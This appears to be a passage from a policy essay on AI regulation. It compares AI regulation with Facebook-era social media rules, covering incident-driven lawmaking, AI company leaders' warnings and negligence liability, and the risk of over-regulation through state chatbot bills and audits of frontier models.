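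A government that relies on incidents to prompt legislation may also pass bad laws. Vykhrest cites Germany's NetzDG, a law against illegal speech online that she considers too blunt because legislators wrote it in response to a crisis. After the attack on Hugging Face, a legislature might regulate test environments in detail and ignore the use of models to build weapons, which has not yet caused as visible an incident.

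### When the industry gives the warning

In 2021 Facebook's head of safety told senators that the company's research was not a bombshell, whereas in 2026 people at the AI companies were telling the public that their own work might kill everyone. After METR's report on Anthropic, the commentator Zvi asked in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* why anyone was surprised, since people inside the labs "were already shouting from the rooftops".

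Because leaders of AI companies have themselves warned of disaster, campaigners no longer have to prove that the companies know about the danger, which was the hardest part of the case against Facebook. The warnings could also help in court. A negligence claim usually requires that the company could have foreseen the harm, and a company whose leaders predicted a disaster would struggle to call it unforeseeable. Warnings sometimes protect a company from claims by customers who accepted the risk, as labels on cigarette packets helped tobacco companies, but most victims of an AI catastrophe would not have accepted the risk.

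The warnings are still opinions, and even well-informed people have been wrong about how fast AI is improving. Zvi notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Both underestimated the speed-up, but others could overestimate the danger. People who think AI will be extraordinarily powerful may also be more likely to join AI labs, which would make lab staff a biased sample.

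Open warnings from AI companies also make it harder to know what to ask of those companies. Senators could demand that Facebook release its research and stop denying the problem. When an AI company agrees that its work is dangerous, says it supports regulation and continues the work, senators still have to decide which tests it must pass and who can stop it if it fails. The company's employees can help with those details.

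### Could the comparison lead to too much regulation?

Critics of new AI laws instead see social media as a case where legislators acted on fears that turned out to be exaggerated. In *What Facebook criticism can teach us about A.I. criticism*, Read argues that misinformation campaigns on social media mostly failed and were far from the main cause of political instability. He therefore doubts that cheaper fakes made with AI will change much. Appel, who supports regulation, notes that politicians kept accusing platforms of bias against conservatives although research had found no evidence of it.

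Ambrose makes the most direct case against copying social media rules. She counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbots by August 2026 and warned that they could produce a patchwork that is hard to follow and does little for children.

Even if Odgers is right about teenage depression and Read is right about misinformation, it was a mistake to let Facebook decide what researchers could see, so the lesson that Napoli and Adi draw still stands. With better access to data, researchers might have settled more of these disputes years ago, some of them in the companies' favour. Independent tests of frontier models could likewise show that some fears about AI are unfounded.

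The harm done by a mistaken policy also varies. A law that keeps teenagers away from a harmless chatbot takes something useful from millions of people, and age checks can compromise adults' privacy. Audits of frontier models directly affect a handful of very large companies, though delays also hurt the people who would have used those models. A government can relax the audits if they prove unnecessary, as long as it has set a date to review them.
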